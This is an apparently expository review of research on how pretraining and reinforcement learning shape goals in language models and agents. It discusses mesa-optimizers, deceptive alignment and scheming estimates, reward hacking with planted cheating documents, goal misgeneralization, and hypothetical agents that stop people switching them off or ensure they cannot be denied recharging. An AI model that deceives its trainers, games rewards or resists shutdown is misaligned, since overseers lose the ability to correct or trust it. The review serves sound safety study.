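The team tested saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from different points in its training. Each version received 500 steps of reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points and random rewards by 0.5. After 3,896 billion tokens, accuracy started at only 2.5%, but correct rewards added 79.5 points and random rewards 4.3. OLMo-2's developers then switched to a selected mixture of text with more task-focused material. Five billion tokens into this phase, accuracy started at 13.5% and random rewards added 26.8 points.

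The last result is unstable. Four of the eight runs reached 59% to 77.5% and produced nearly all of the average gain. Across twelve versions from the same phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the starting network matters. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from five billion tokens into the next phase, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later version gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. In another test, they trained a model with random rewards on prompts that contained a standard instruction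 to solve a maths problem, followed by meaningless random tokens. Its score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%.

Rewards with no information about arithmetic cannot have taught the model arithmetic, so in the successful runs the ability must have come from prediction. Mao and colleagues suggest that these rewards may only have taught the model a better way to choose its output tokens. In their experiments, correct rewards did far better than random ones at the end of pretraining, but they achieved almost nothing when the network had seen only 34 billion tokens.

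### The parity experiment

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, reproduced the two stages in a network small enough to train from random weights. Its task is to find the parity of 50 bits, each written as +1 or −1, which is their product. In 75% of the training sequences, the answer follows directly after the bits. The other 25% show the working as a list of running products:

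$$x_1,\quad x_1x_2,\quad x_1x_2x_3,\quad \dots,\quad x_1x_2\cdots x_{50} .$$

After pretraining on more than ten million sequences, the network's preferred answers were right half the time, the same as guessing. Switching instead to reinforcement learning after about five million sequences, with a reward for a correct final answer, raised accuracy to 100% within a few dozen small updates.

The network had already learned parity from prediction, although it appeared to learn it from reward. When it sampled its output from its own probabilities, it wrote out the running products a quarter of the time and got those answers right. The accuracy test did not detect this ability because it took the most likely token at each step. If $p$ is the share of long sequences, the probability of stopping after the first bit is $(1-p)/(1+p)$, which is 0.6 when $p$ is 0.25. Stopping was therefore the most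 likely choice, so in the test the network stopped there and gave the first bit as its answer.

The effect of reward is easiest to see in a version that trains only on the network's own correct sequences. All the long sequences are correct and half of the short ones are, so the share of long sequences becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \tfrac12(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p} .$$

Each round doubles the odds of a long sequence, so the share of long sequences rises from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. Once the share exceeds one third, the most likely output is the full working, and accuracy jumps to 100%. Reaching that threshold would take six rounds from a starting share of 1%, but a share of zero would never increase. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that, for a simplified linear model, the two stages together learn parity efficiently as long as worked examples are not exponentially rare in the number of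 bits.

Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, which they first trained on school maths problems where only 5% of the answers included the working. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched the performance of a model that had imitated a full set of worked solutions. It then kept improving, and its solutions no longer resembled those in that set. They think it was drawing on its original pretraining by then. The parity experiment explains the initial catch-up much better than the later improvement.

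### Mid-training and the size of the change

The OLMo-2 and parity results help explain why developers now add mid-training, a phase between ordinary pretraining and reinforcement learning. It keeps the prediction loss but uses text chosen to resemble the later tasks. It is meant to make success common enough for reward to provide a signal, and to leave less for reinforcement learning to change. In OLMo-2, the first five billion tokens of mid-training increased the amount of text the model had seen by only 0.13%, but raised its starting accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 2.5% to 13.5%.

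Tang and colleagues recommend filling this phase with difficult records of agents at work, because most natural text repeats basic facts. Designers who follow this advice choose the text with the later rewards in mind, so the goals of reinforcement learning influence what the network learns by prediction, even though no reward gradient reaches the network during this phase.

Reinforcement learning appears to change the network little. Mukherjee and others found in 2025 that its updates are small and relatively sparse, according to Morris and colleagues. In Morris and colleagues' own experiments, training 13 parameters was enough for a clear improvement. Larger models also needed smaller updates to come close to their best performance, as one would expect if they already contain more of what the task requires.

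However, the size of an update is an imperfect measure of its effect, because a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. In the 13-number method, several weight matrices share each number, so a few numbers can affect much of the network. Given such small updates, the network is unlikely to have learned an elaborate world model from reward at this stage, but training could still have made an important change in how it uses the one it already had.

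### Predicting the results of an agent's own actions

Language-model agents seem to benefit from further training on prediction after pretraining, which suggests that pretraining doesn't teach them everything they need to know about their surroundings. Web text mostly records what other people did, and it may contain few examples of what happens when a particular agent clicks a certain button or types a certain command.

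*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains language agents on the consequences of their own actions in settings without explicit rewards. The agent starts exploring from points in expert demonstrations, so it encounters later stages of a task as well as the opening steps. In one method, a short warm-up trains the agent's own network as an implicit world model, which avoids the overhead of planning with a separate simulator. In another, the agent reflects on how its poor choices turned out compared with better ones, and is then trained on the explanations it writes.

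Later work has moved prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, making it a true auxiliary loss. Lu and colleagues' Llama shopping agent rarely succeeded when trained on reward alone, but adding the predictive loss raised its success rate by 58 percentage points. Pretraining had evidently not prepared this model to learn the task well from reward alone.

Shrivastava and colleagues' terminal agents started out better. Reward alone improved their success but hardly changed how well they predicted the terminal's output, which is consistent with reward selecting among behaviors the model already had. Adding the predictive loss raised success by about 9 more points. In both cases the extra loss helped a pretrained network, but it helped far more when the network initially did little that reward could reinforce.

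### A model and a policy in one network

Nobody has run the same reinforcement learning at scale on a network with random weights. Tang and colleagues describe training reasoning "from scratch", but they start from a pretrained model. The closest substitute is the OLMo-2 version pretrained on 34 billion tokens, which gained almost nothing from correct rewards. But the run was short, at 500 steps, and it shows only that reward failed at that stage of pretraining under those conditions. MuZero did eventually learn to play Go from reward alone, though self-play gave it successes from the start.

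Pretraining gives a language model an initial policy for reinforcement learning, as well as a model of the world. Much of the text it learns to predict consists of people solving problems, arguing, giving instructions and correcting themselves, and a network that predicts this text well can also produce it. Dreamer uses a transition model to predict what follows an action and a separate network to choose the action, whereas a language model uses the same next-token distribution for both.

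Traces of the imitated behaviour survive reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues used no human-written solutions in their model's reinforcement learning, yet its output still included the phrase "brain fart" for some errors and self-congratulation when a step worked. They suspect that these habits come from internet forums. The parity network also began with the complete procedure for its task, and reward only had to make that procedure more common. Neither result shows whether a model of the world would have been enough without the imitated behaviour.

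The racing-car experiment better separated learning how the environment responds from imitating skilled behaviour, because Ha and Schmidhuber trained its world model on random driving, which contained no skill to copy. A comparable test for language models would pretrain one network on records of how an environment responds to random actions, and another on skilled actions with the environment's responses removed. Both would then learn the same task from the same sparse reward. If the first network learned faster, its advantage could not have come from imitating skilled behaviour.

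## What separate origins of model and objective mean for the goals an agent learns

If an agent learns its world model from prediction and its goal from reward, the two have separate origins. Hubinger and colleagues mainly analysed a different case, in which a whole network is trained on one objective and its model, search and mesa-objective may all develop together. Other researchers have proposed agents that keep these parts separate, which changes where a wrong goal can form.

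### When training favours a mesa-optimizer

Let $O_{\text{base}}$ be the objective used in training and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ the objective inside the network. If the network always finds the best policy for its own objective, training solves

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right].$$

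Training scores only the policy, so it cannot distinguish between mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose an agent earns reward for lamplight, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which lights it ten seconds later. An agent that maximises button presses will behave exactly like one that maximises light.

Hubinger and colleagues expect mesa-optimizers mainly in diverse environments, and they illustrate this with a simple model. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. The environment has $N$ situations, each of which needs a different policy. Training can tune the network's response to each situation, or it can build a search process that contributes $x$ bits in whichever situation comes up. If building the search costs $f(x)$ bits, the total for each situation is

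$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

Suppose each bit of search takes $c$ bits to build, so that $f(x) = cx$. The total then rises with $x$ only if $N$ is greater than $c$. If $c$ is 1,000, search is worthwhile once the environment has more than 1,000 situations.

Other conditions also affect whether a network learns to search. A general procedure for solving mazes has a shorter description than the list of turns for one long maze, so a strong bias towards simple networks could produce a search process even from training on a single maze. Memory and a large network make search easier to implement. A penalty on computation time discourages it, and a built-in search algorithm reduces the need for a learned one. Tasks that involve people may also favour mesa-optimizers, because a network that can model how people pursue goals could use the same machinery to pursue its own.

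Some of these arguments assume that the world model must be learned from reward. In the simple model, $f(x)$ covers everything the search needs, which presumably includes predicting what actions do. If a predictive loss has already built that part, and this halves the requirement to 500 bits, search becomes worthwhile in environments half as diverse. Hubinger and colleagues also note that much of a search process may have to exist before it improves performance at all, which makes it hard for gradient descent to reach. A predictive loss could build the model before any such improvement appears. The advantages of search in diverse environments, and of having memory, do not depend on where the model came from.

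A predictive loss also affects which goals an agent is likely to learn. Suppose a robot earns reward for clean floors. It needs to model how its movements sweep the floor in order to pursue sweeping, and it must also model how sweeping makes floors clean in order to pursue cleanliness itself. Under reward alone, the second relationship becomes useful only after the robot has learned the first, so Hubinger and colleagues expect agents to start with proxies such as sweeping. A predictive loss can teach both relationships at once, which weakens this argument, but it does not determine which outcome the robot will pursue.

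A better model can also expose a bad goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives another example, in which a robot's mesa-objective is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. Its model wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt, so the robot cleans well until its model improves enough to correct that error.

### Built-in drives and a learned critic

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an architecture in which the world model and the objective are separate modules. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a cost module outputs a single number that measures the agent's "discomfort". Its intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent, while its critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The agent searches for actions that keep the cost low over the long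 run, so it is an optimizer by design.

Steven Byrnes takes a similar view of the brain in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, where he compares the intrinsic cost to innate drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity. The drives steer an agent that has learned a model of the world, but they do not contain that model themselves. The critic learns from experience which situations and plans tend to satisfy the drives. Such an agent can know that something would satisfy a drive without pursuing it, just as Byrnes says he isn't trying to get heroin.

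The intrinsic cost could encode the wrong goals even though it never changes once installed. LeCun suggests drives for human company, praise and joy, but nobody can write a formula that detects joy in a video. Byrnes supposes that designers would ask people to rate video frames, train a network to reproduce the ratings, and freeze it. The frozen network is in effect a reward predictor, and it may give badly wrong scores to scenes unlike the ones people rated. The critic may likewise give badly wrong cost estimates for plans unlike anything the agent has tried.

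Search makes these errors more dangerous because it looks for the plans with the best scores, and a plan may score well only because of an error. In Byrnes's example, an agent edits films of happy people and discovers a strange texture that raises its score far more than real happiness does. It then has a reason to stop people from switching the film off.

Even an accurate drive can cause trouble, since an agent that needs a full battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. LeCun's proposal also includes drives meant to produce empathy. Byrnes accepts that such drives must be possible, because most people have them, but he claims that nobody yet knows how to write them as code. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might address his objections.

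### Planners with a goal image

A simpler design has no drives and no critic. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a video model from Meta and a version of it for controlling robot arms. The team froze the video encoder and trained a predictor on about 62 hours of robot video, with no rewards and no labels for success or failure. As with LeWorldModel, the goal is an image, here a photograph that someone supplies. The planner looks for the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ that minimise

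$$\lVert P(a_1, \dots, a_T;\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1 ,$$

where $P$ predicts the features of the final image, $s$ is the arm's position, $z$ holds the features of the current image and $z_g$ holds those of the photograph. The planner samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones around them and repeats. The robot carries out the first action and then plans again.

In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm always reached its target position. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three photographs and a fixed schedule for switching between them, so they also chose the intermediate goals.

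This planner has no learned value function, reward predictor or policy, so the agent has few places to form a goal of its own. But the objective can still differ from what the person meant. If the goal is given as a photograph of a cup on a shelf, the distance to it also depends on the lighting and everything else on the shelf. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) measured an extreme case in which the features that encoded position made up only 0.5% to 0.7% of the distance to the goal, and a controller that minimised this distance succeeded 1.7% of the time.

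*RoboJEPA* (2026) still plans by distance to a goal image, but other researchers have added learned parts. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the results of distance-based planning as promising but limited, and uses values to guide the search. *V-JEPA 2* suggests training a policy in imagination to give the planner a better starting point. Such additions may make planning faster or more reliable, but each is also a new place where a wrong goal can form.

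### Reward predictors and imagined practice

Dreamer, which trains its policy inside its world model, has all of these learned parts. Its reward predictor could learn the wrong objective in the maze where every door is red. If the predictor assigns reward to red things, Dreamer will train its policy to reach them, however accurate the world model is.

Learning to predict reward removes some ambiguity. Hubinger and colleagues note that training then favours accurate predictions even where an inaccurate one would lead to equally good behaviour. In the lamp example, reward arrives when the lamp lights up, not when the agent presses the button, so a reward predictor that sees only the present moment has to associate reward with the lamp. A predictor with memory could still rely on a button press ten seconds earlier. Learning to predict reward does not help in the red-door example, because colour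 and shape predict reward equally well. As Hubinger and colleagues put it, a learned model of the objective remains underdetermined outside the training data.

The value function can also be wrong about states the agent has rarely visited, and the policy may misgeneralise even if the reward predictor is right. Training in imagination is still reinforcement learning, so all of Hubinger and colleagues' arguments about mesa-optimizers apply to the policy network. If the policy network develops its own objective, correcting the reward predictor will not change the agent's behaviour until the policy has trained again, whereas a planner that re-evaluates outcomes at each step responds to a new objective immediately.

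### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose leaving out the goal. Their Scientist AI has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories, weighted by their probability. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe the principle behind this design as separating understanding from preferences about what happens.

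The Scientist AI proposal holds that an AI is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers some outcomes to others. A classifier that learns to report accurate probabilities has no such preference, but it would have one if its training counted errors on one class double. Scientist AI would output only probabilities, keep no memory between questions, and learn from a fixed set of data.

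Goals could still arise in a predictive system in several ways. If training rewarded accuracy over the long run, the system could raise its score by making the world more predictable. A prediction can also make itself true, as when a forecast of a bank run starts one, so more than one prediction may be correct, and the choice between them affects the world. The 2025 paper suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its prediction. A user could also build an agent by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do and then doing it.

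The hardest case to rule out is a hidden agent inside the predictor. A theory could explain the data well and also contain a goal that influences its answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that theories become exponentially less probable as they get longer, so ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" make a theory 1,024 times less likely. Planning would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. But a good predictor of human behaviour already has to model planning. A hidden agent that reused this machinery might need few extra bits, and if it answered honestly on all the training data, that data would not count against it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that this threat needs more research.

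*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal argument. The training data would record most text as "someone wrote X", and the predictor would estimate separately whether X is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, says this removes the incentive to imitate goal-directed or deceptive writing. Training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning developers would never adjust or select a predictor because of what happened after people used its answers.

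The 2026 paper then bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \cdot R .$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random networks at any level of training loss, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The paper does not measure either number. It argues that $R$ is small because a dangerous predictor has to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that $C$ is small because nothing in training rewards this. But $C$ could be large if training favours networks with reusable planning machinery over others with the same loss because the machinery helps them predict people.

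The paper acknowledges that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and that an optimizer inside it might give coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. It argues that such an optimizer would either show up in the explanations or raise the training loss. This argument is hard to test at present because the paper sets requirements for processing the data but provides no method for meeting them. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* instead predicts the same alignment failures as in agentic AI.

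### Inspecting and replacing a separate objective

The best argument for separation is that designers know where to find the objective. With V-JEPA 2, they can change the goal by supplying a new photograph, without retraining. They can also show a separate reward predictor a blue door and read its output before the agent acts. In a network trained only on reward, researchers first have to find out whether an objective exists. In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan inside a Sokoban agent but no stored value for comparing plans.

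Separation also makes repairs easier to check. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* kept the world model and the controller fixed and trained a new component to score predicted outcomes, so any change in behaviour came from the new scores.

The reply is that designers can test only the situations they think of, while a strong search may find others. An objective can pass every test and still give its highest score to Byrnes's strange texture. Designers also learn little from inspecting the objective if the agent does not use it when acting, as with a policy that learned in imagination. Separation therefore helps most when a planner uses the objective for every decision and its search stays close to familiar cases. V-JEPA 2 limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were unusual in the training data. An agent meant to invent new technology could not work under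 such a limit.

### Pointing the objective at the right concept

The case against separation is that a model trained only on prediction may learn features that do not match its designers' goal, and the designers then have to express the goal in terms of those features. When reward trains the features, they have to include whatever the reward has depended on so far.

Goal-image planners show this on a small scale. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* that distance in a model's features may not rank plans by real progress, even if researchers can read the relevant facts from those features. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared three training objectives. The one whose features best predicted distance in space, with a score of 0.99, led to success in 88% of planning tests, while one that scored 0.82 led to success in 98%.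 The paper attributes this to planners needing distances measured in steps, as LeWorldModel's trouble with walls also suggested.

For a goal such as making people happy, the gap could be much wider. A predictive model may represent smiles, praise and high ratings, all of which usually go with happiness. If the agent learned to pursue one of these instead, its goal would look right until a situation arose where that signal no longer matched happiness.

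However, the model often contains the right information, and the only problem is that the objective doesn't use it. Wang and colleagues made distances more useful for planning by training the model to work out which actions lead from one state to another. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) describes several other fixes and adds a second set of features for judging distant subgoals. Prediction may even teach a network concepts that reward would not. In the maze with red doors, a network trained on reward doesn't need to represent a door's shape separately from its colour, but one that has to draw doors and other red objects needs to represent both shape and colour. A designer could then correct the objective with a few labelled pictures of blue doors.

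In this example, a separate model makes the intended goal easier to specify if someone can label what they want. The repairs to goal-image planners also had clear training targets, such as the order of video frames or the action a robot took. Nobody has a comparable target for human welfare, and a model that predicts the world perfectly would not provide one.

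## Whether a pretrained world model makes an agent with its own goals more likely

Language-model agents usually have no separate component for an objective, so any goal has to form inside a pretrained network that already encodes a good deal about the world. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this makes the agent more likely to pursue a goal that nobody intended.

The answer depends on how likely the agent is to search for ways to reach a goal, and on how likely that goal is to be wrong:

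$$\Pr(\text{search for a wrong goal}) = \Pr(\text{search}) \times \Pr(\text{wrong goal} \mid \text{search}).$$

Pretraining could raise one of these probabilities and lower the other. If it doubled the chance of search from 20% to 40% and halved the chance of a wrong goal from 50% to 25%, their product would stay at 10%.

### How pretraining might lower the bar

A mesa-optimizer needs a model of what actions do, a search procedure and an objective. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses these three parts as a simplified picture of a trained network. If training on prediction has already produced the model, training on reward doesn't have to. Prediction may also produce some of the search, because text contains many examples of people making plans, and predicting what they write next may require the network to work out a plan itself. Training on reward would then mainly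 have to produce the objective.

Specifying an objective may take very little information if the network already has the right concept. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) roughly estimates how many parameters a concept takes up in a language model with a trillion parameters. If the model uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a million parameters. Referring to an existing concept should take far less information. A network with $2^{50}$ concepts could give each one a 50-bit label, so making one of them the objective would take only about 50 bits beyond the concept itself. Even a sparse reward could supply that much, since at half a bit per episode the maze agent would receive 50 bits in 100 episodes.

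But reward can favor one goal over another only if the two earn different rewards. In the maze with red doors, pursuing doors and pursuing red things earn the same reward, so more episodes would not help. Which goal the agent came to pursue would depend on what the network already contained and on which goal was easier for gradient descent to reach.

The weakest step in the argument is from having a world model to searching with it. The 50 bits specify the label but not the connections that would make the network choose actions based on it. SPR, an Atari agent that learned to predict its own features, trained a transition model but never used it to choose actions.

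### Whether the model or the goal comes first

Hubinger expects training to improve an agent's model of the world before it gets the goal right. His example is an agent that learned the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It did equally well whether it pursued the coin or just ran to the right, so a more accurate goal would not have increased its reward until someone moved the coin. Better knowledge of the game's obstacles would have helped all along. He also points out that developers use far more computing power for pretraining, which mostly builds the world model, than for fine-tuning, which mostly adjusts the goal.

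He calls the result an overhang, meaning that the network contains more information about what its trainers want than its goal reflects. Gradient descent could close this gap by replacing the goal with a pointer to the network's concept of what the trainers want. It could also keep the existing goal and extend it over a longer period. An agent that wants gold coins for all time, and understands that it is in training, might conclude that it will get more coins later if it behaves as its trainers want now. This behavior is called deceptive alignment, and Carlsmith uses the term "schemers" for agents that do it to gain power.

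Hubinger thinks gradient descent would reach deception more easily than a correct pointer, because the pointer has to be right in every training situation, while almost any long-term goal would lead a deceptive agent to the same good behaviour. Once an agent was deceptive, reward would no longer correct its goal. His best guess is that training produces deceptive agents by default. However, he assumes environments so demanding that every successful agent fully understands what its trainers want. He also notes that a deceptive agent has to do extra reasoning. He guesses that pretraining alone would not make a language model deceptive, because predicting text is a simple objective.

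Carlsmith doubts that gradient descent could easily turn an honest agent into a deceptive one. Gradient descent makes small changes that improve reward immediately, and an agent that cares only slightly more about the future than before may gain nothing from deception. He still puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning on varied, lengthy tasks, if it is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

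An agent can have the wrong goal without being able to deceive its trainers. A maze agent knows nothing about its trainers, so it can't deceive them, but it can still pursue red things instead of doors.

### A good model also contains the intended goal

A network that knows a great deal about the world probably has concepts close to what its trainers want. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that earns reward for gold coins and first learns to collect round gold things. This goal needs only a small correction to become the intended one, and training was already pushing the agent in that direction before it understood its situation. But many more goals would motivate scheming, so one of those may be closer to the agent's current goal. Similarly, if an area has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones, the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese, even if the typical Mexican one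 is no further away.

He also uses the 50-bit estimate to answer another argument for expecting wrong goals, that training favours simple goals and the simplest ones are rarely what people intend. Even if the simplest goal took no bits to specify, it would save only about 50 parameters out of a trillion, at one parameter per bit. If a pretrained network needs few parameters to represent a goal, which is a premise of the argument for a lowered bar, then simplicity does little to favour a wrong goal.

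Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that deception is unlikely if an agent learns its world model before it has goals. A pretrained language model has concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical limits before it pursues any goal, so fine-tuning only has to make it pursue them. Its concept of an ethical limit may be wrong in places, but it can't deceive anyone about an error it doesn't know it has. Mistakes caused by the error lose reward, and the resulting updates improve the concept. By contrast, an agent that wanted paperclips and had a separate concept of its trainers' goal could start deceiving them at once.

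Wheaton also thinks pretraining is unlikely to create long-term goals. Training scores each token prediction separately, so a network gains nothing by doing worse on one token to do better on a later one.

Wheaton and Hubinger agree that knowledge of the world mostly comes first, but they disagree about whether the network already has goals by the time it understands what its trainers want. Hubinger assumes that crude goals develop early, alongside the world model, as they might in an agent that learns from reward throughout. Wheaton assumes that a pretrained network has almost no goals, except perhaps predicting the next token. Wheaton's order better fits how developers train language models, though these models also learn to imitate people who have goals.

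Wheaton's conclusion depends on training that includes cases where the intended goal and its rivals earn different rewards. He thinks a near-perfect rival is hard to imagine on varied tasks, but the maze with red doors shows that one can easily arise on narrow tasks. He limits the argument to fields with plenty of pretraining data, which may exclude robotics. He gives no separate estimates for the steps behind his figure of 1%, so it is better read as a statement of confidence than as a calculation.

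### Agents that earn reward without searching for it

An agent may also have no objective at all. A maze agent can follow a memorised route, and a language model can earn reward by repeating a method it learned from text. Carlsmith describes a "messy" kind of goal-directedness, in which goals and abilities are mixed together in habits and rules of thumb. Such an agent has no single goal label for training to change, so redirecting it towards a distant goal would mean altering many habits at once. Pretraining could make search less likely, since a network that already has good habits may earn nearly all the available reward without searching.

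*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) rejects the common assumption that an agent trained on reward will come to want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose to get reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without reward. In the REINFORCE update, the return only determines how much the policy changes. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it, so an agent trained to reach doors may come to want doors or red things, or may not want anything in particular.

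In a note added in 2023, Turner explains that the essay concerns model-free policy gradients, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The choice of algorithm matters, since MuZero's search explicitly looks for moves with high predicted rewards and values. Pretraining complicates the question for language models, because a network trained on text about reinforcement learning has a concept of reward that could become a goal. Turner's argument shows only that this isn't inevitable.

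### Planning inside language models

If pretraining supplies part of a search procedure, researchers should be able to find planning inside language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for it in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it internally represents a later word, and that representation causes it both to produce the word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

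In one test, a model completes the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" instead of "a", it has to anticipate the word "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen identified internal features that represented the later word. Setting these features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five greatly improved results on examples the models had got wrong. Even the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had such features.

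This is causal evidence of planning, but only a word or two ahead. The team also had the models complete 985 rhyming couplets. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often settled on a rhyme early, but they seldom chose the words before it to fit. Planning increased with model size, so larger models may plan further ahead. The models in the main tests had also been instruction-tuned (trained to follow requests), so those tests can't show how much of the planning came from pretraining.

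In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning. They examined 60 programming tasks that the tuned version could solve. They counted a feature as planning only if it represented a word still to come, and if suppressing it early removed that word and changed the text leading up to it. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python indexes as 1. A feature for the "1" was already active when the model chose a comma several tokens earlier. When the team suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and its program failed.

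The pretrained version also planned, but less effectively. It consistently solved the tasks that the tuned model handled without planning and did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refined planning that pretraining had already produced. This is the most direct support here for the idea that prediction can supply part of a search procedure. However, they selected tasks the tuned model could solve, so the comparison favours it. Instruction tuning also differs from training on a sparse reward.

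A mesa-optimizer also has to compare options. Nainani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Before starting the line, the model represented both "rabbit" and "habit". It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when researchers suppressed that word's features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Gemma completed the same couplet without planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that models keep information about correct continuations they don't use, and that how far ahead they plan depends on the task.

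Keeping several options in memory is a step towards search, but none of these results shows a network scoring the options against an objective. The goals are also very short-lived, such as ending a line with "rabbit". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) adds that researchers need to know both what information a network contains and what it uses, as in the Sokoban experiments. These studies therefore support the claim that pretrained networks contain parts of a planner, but they don't show whether reward turns those parts into a search for ways to reach a lasting goal.

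### Goals that develop during training on reward

Research on wrong goals has mostly measured what agents do, not how they do it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language-model version of the CoinRun experiment. Models trained on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always option A came to pursue that position instead of the right answer. Later training without the bias reversed the change, but unevenly. A pretrained model has a concept of a correct answer, but having that concept was not enough to make answering correctly the goal. Wheaton dismisses toy examples like this because the wrong goal works perfectly throughout training.

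A wrong goal can also survive if it fails only rarely. If one maze in a thousand has a blue door, an agent that pursues red things loses at most 0.1% of the average reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training which approximately maximises average reward can leave such a goal in place. The paper compares this with training that minimises the agent's worst regret, the largest gap between its reward and the best possible reward. Minimising worst regret would keep returning the agent to mazes with blue doors until it handled them. In grid worlds, the standard method of training on average reward produced wrong goals. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the best policy.

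*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether early goals influence later ones. The agents started from random weights and trained with PPO in mazes that changed every episode. They received a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, and −0.1 for all other steps. Twelve agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and another 96 then trained on a second object for 3 million more. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, running 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

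To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the chance of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ as

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} .$$

If the scores differ by 1, the agent should choose the higher-scoring object 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agents chose more often in the remaining pairs with 89.7% accuracy. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects they had never encountered in training. A network could produce these preferences without search by responding more strongly to crosses than to rings.

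Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two objects shared a feature, such as their colour, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Reversing the stages could significantly change its final preferences, so order matters for goals, as Hubinger and Wheaton both assume. But both stages used reward, so the experiment does not show what happens when an agent learns a model before it has a goal.

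Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, address this question more directly, using language models. They reproduced an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to earn reward by passing programming tests without solving the problem, known as reward hacking, also began to misbehave elsewhere. The team trained four open models to predict about 70,000 invented documents describing three ways to cheat. After instruction tuning, the team trained the models on reward in an environment where all three methods worked.

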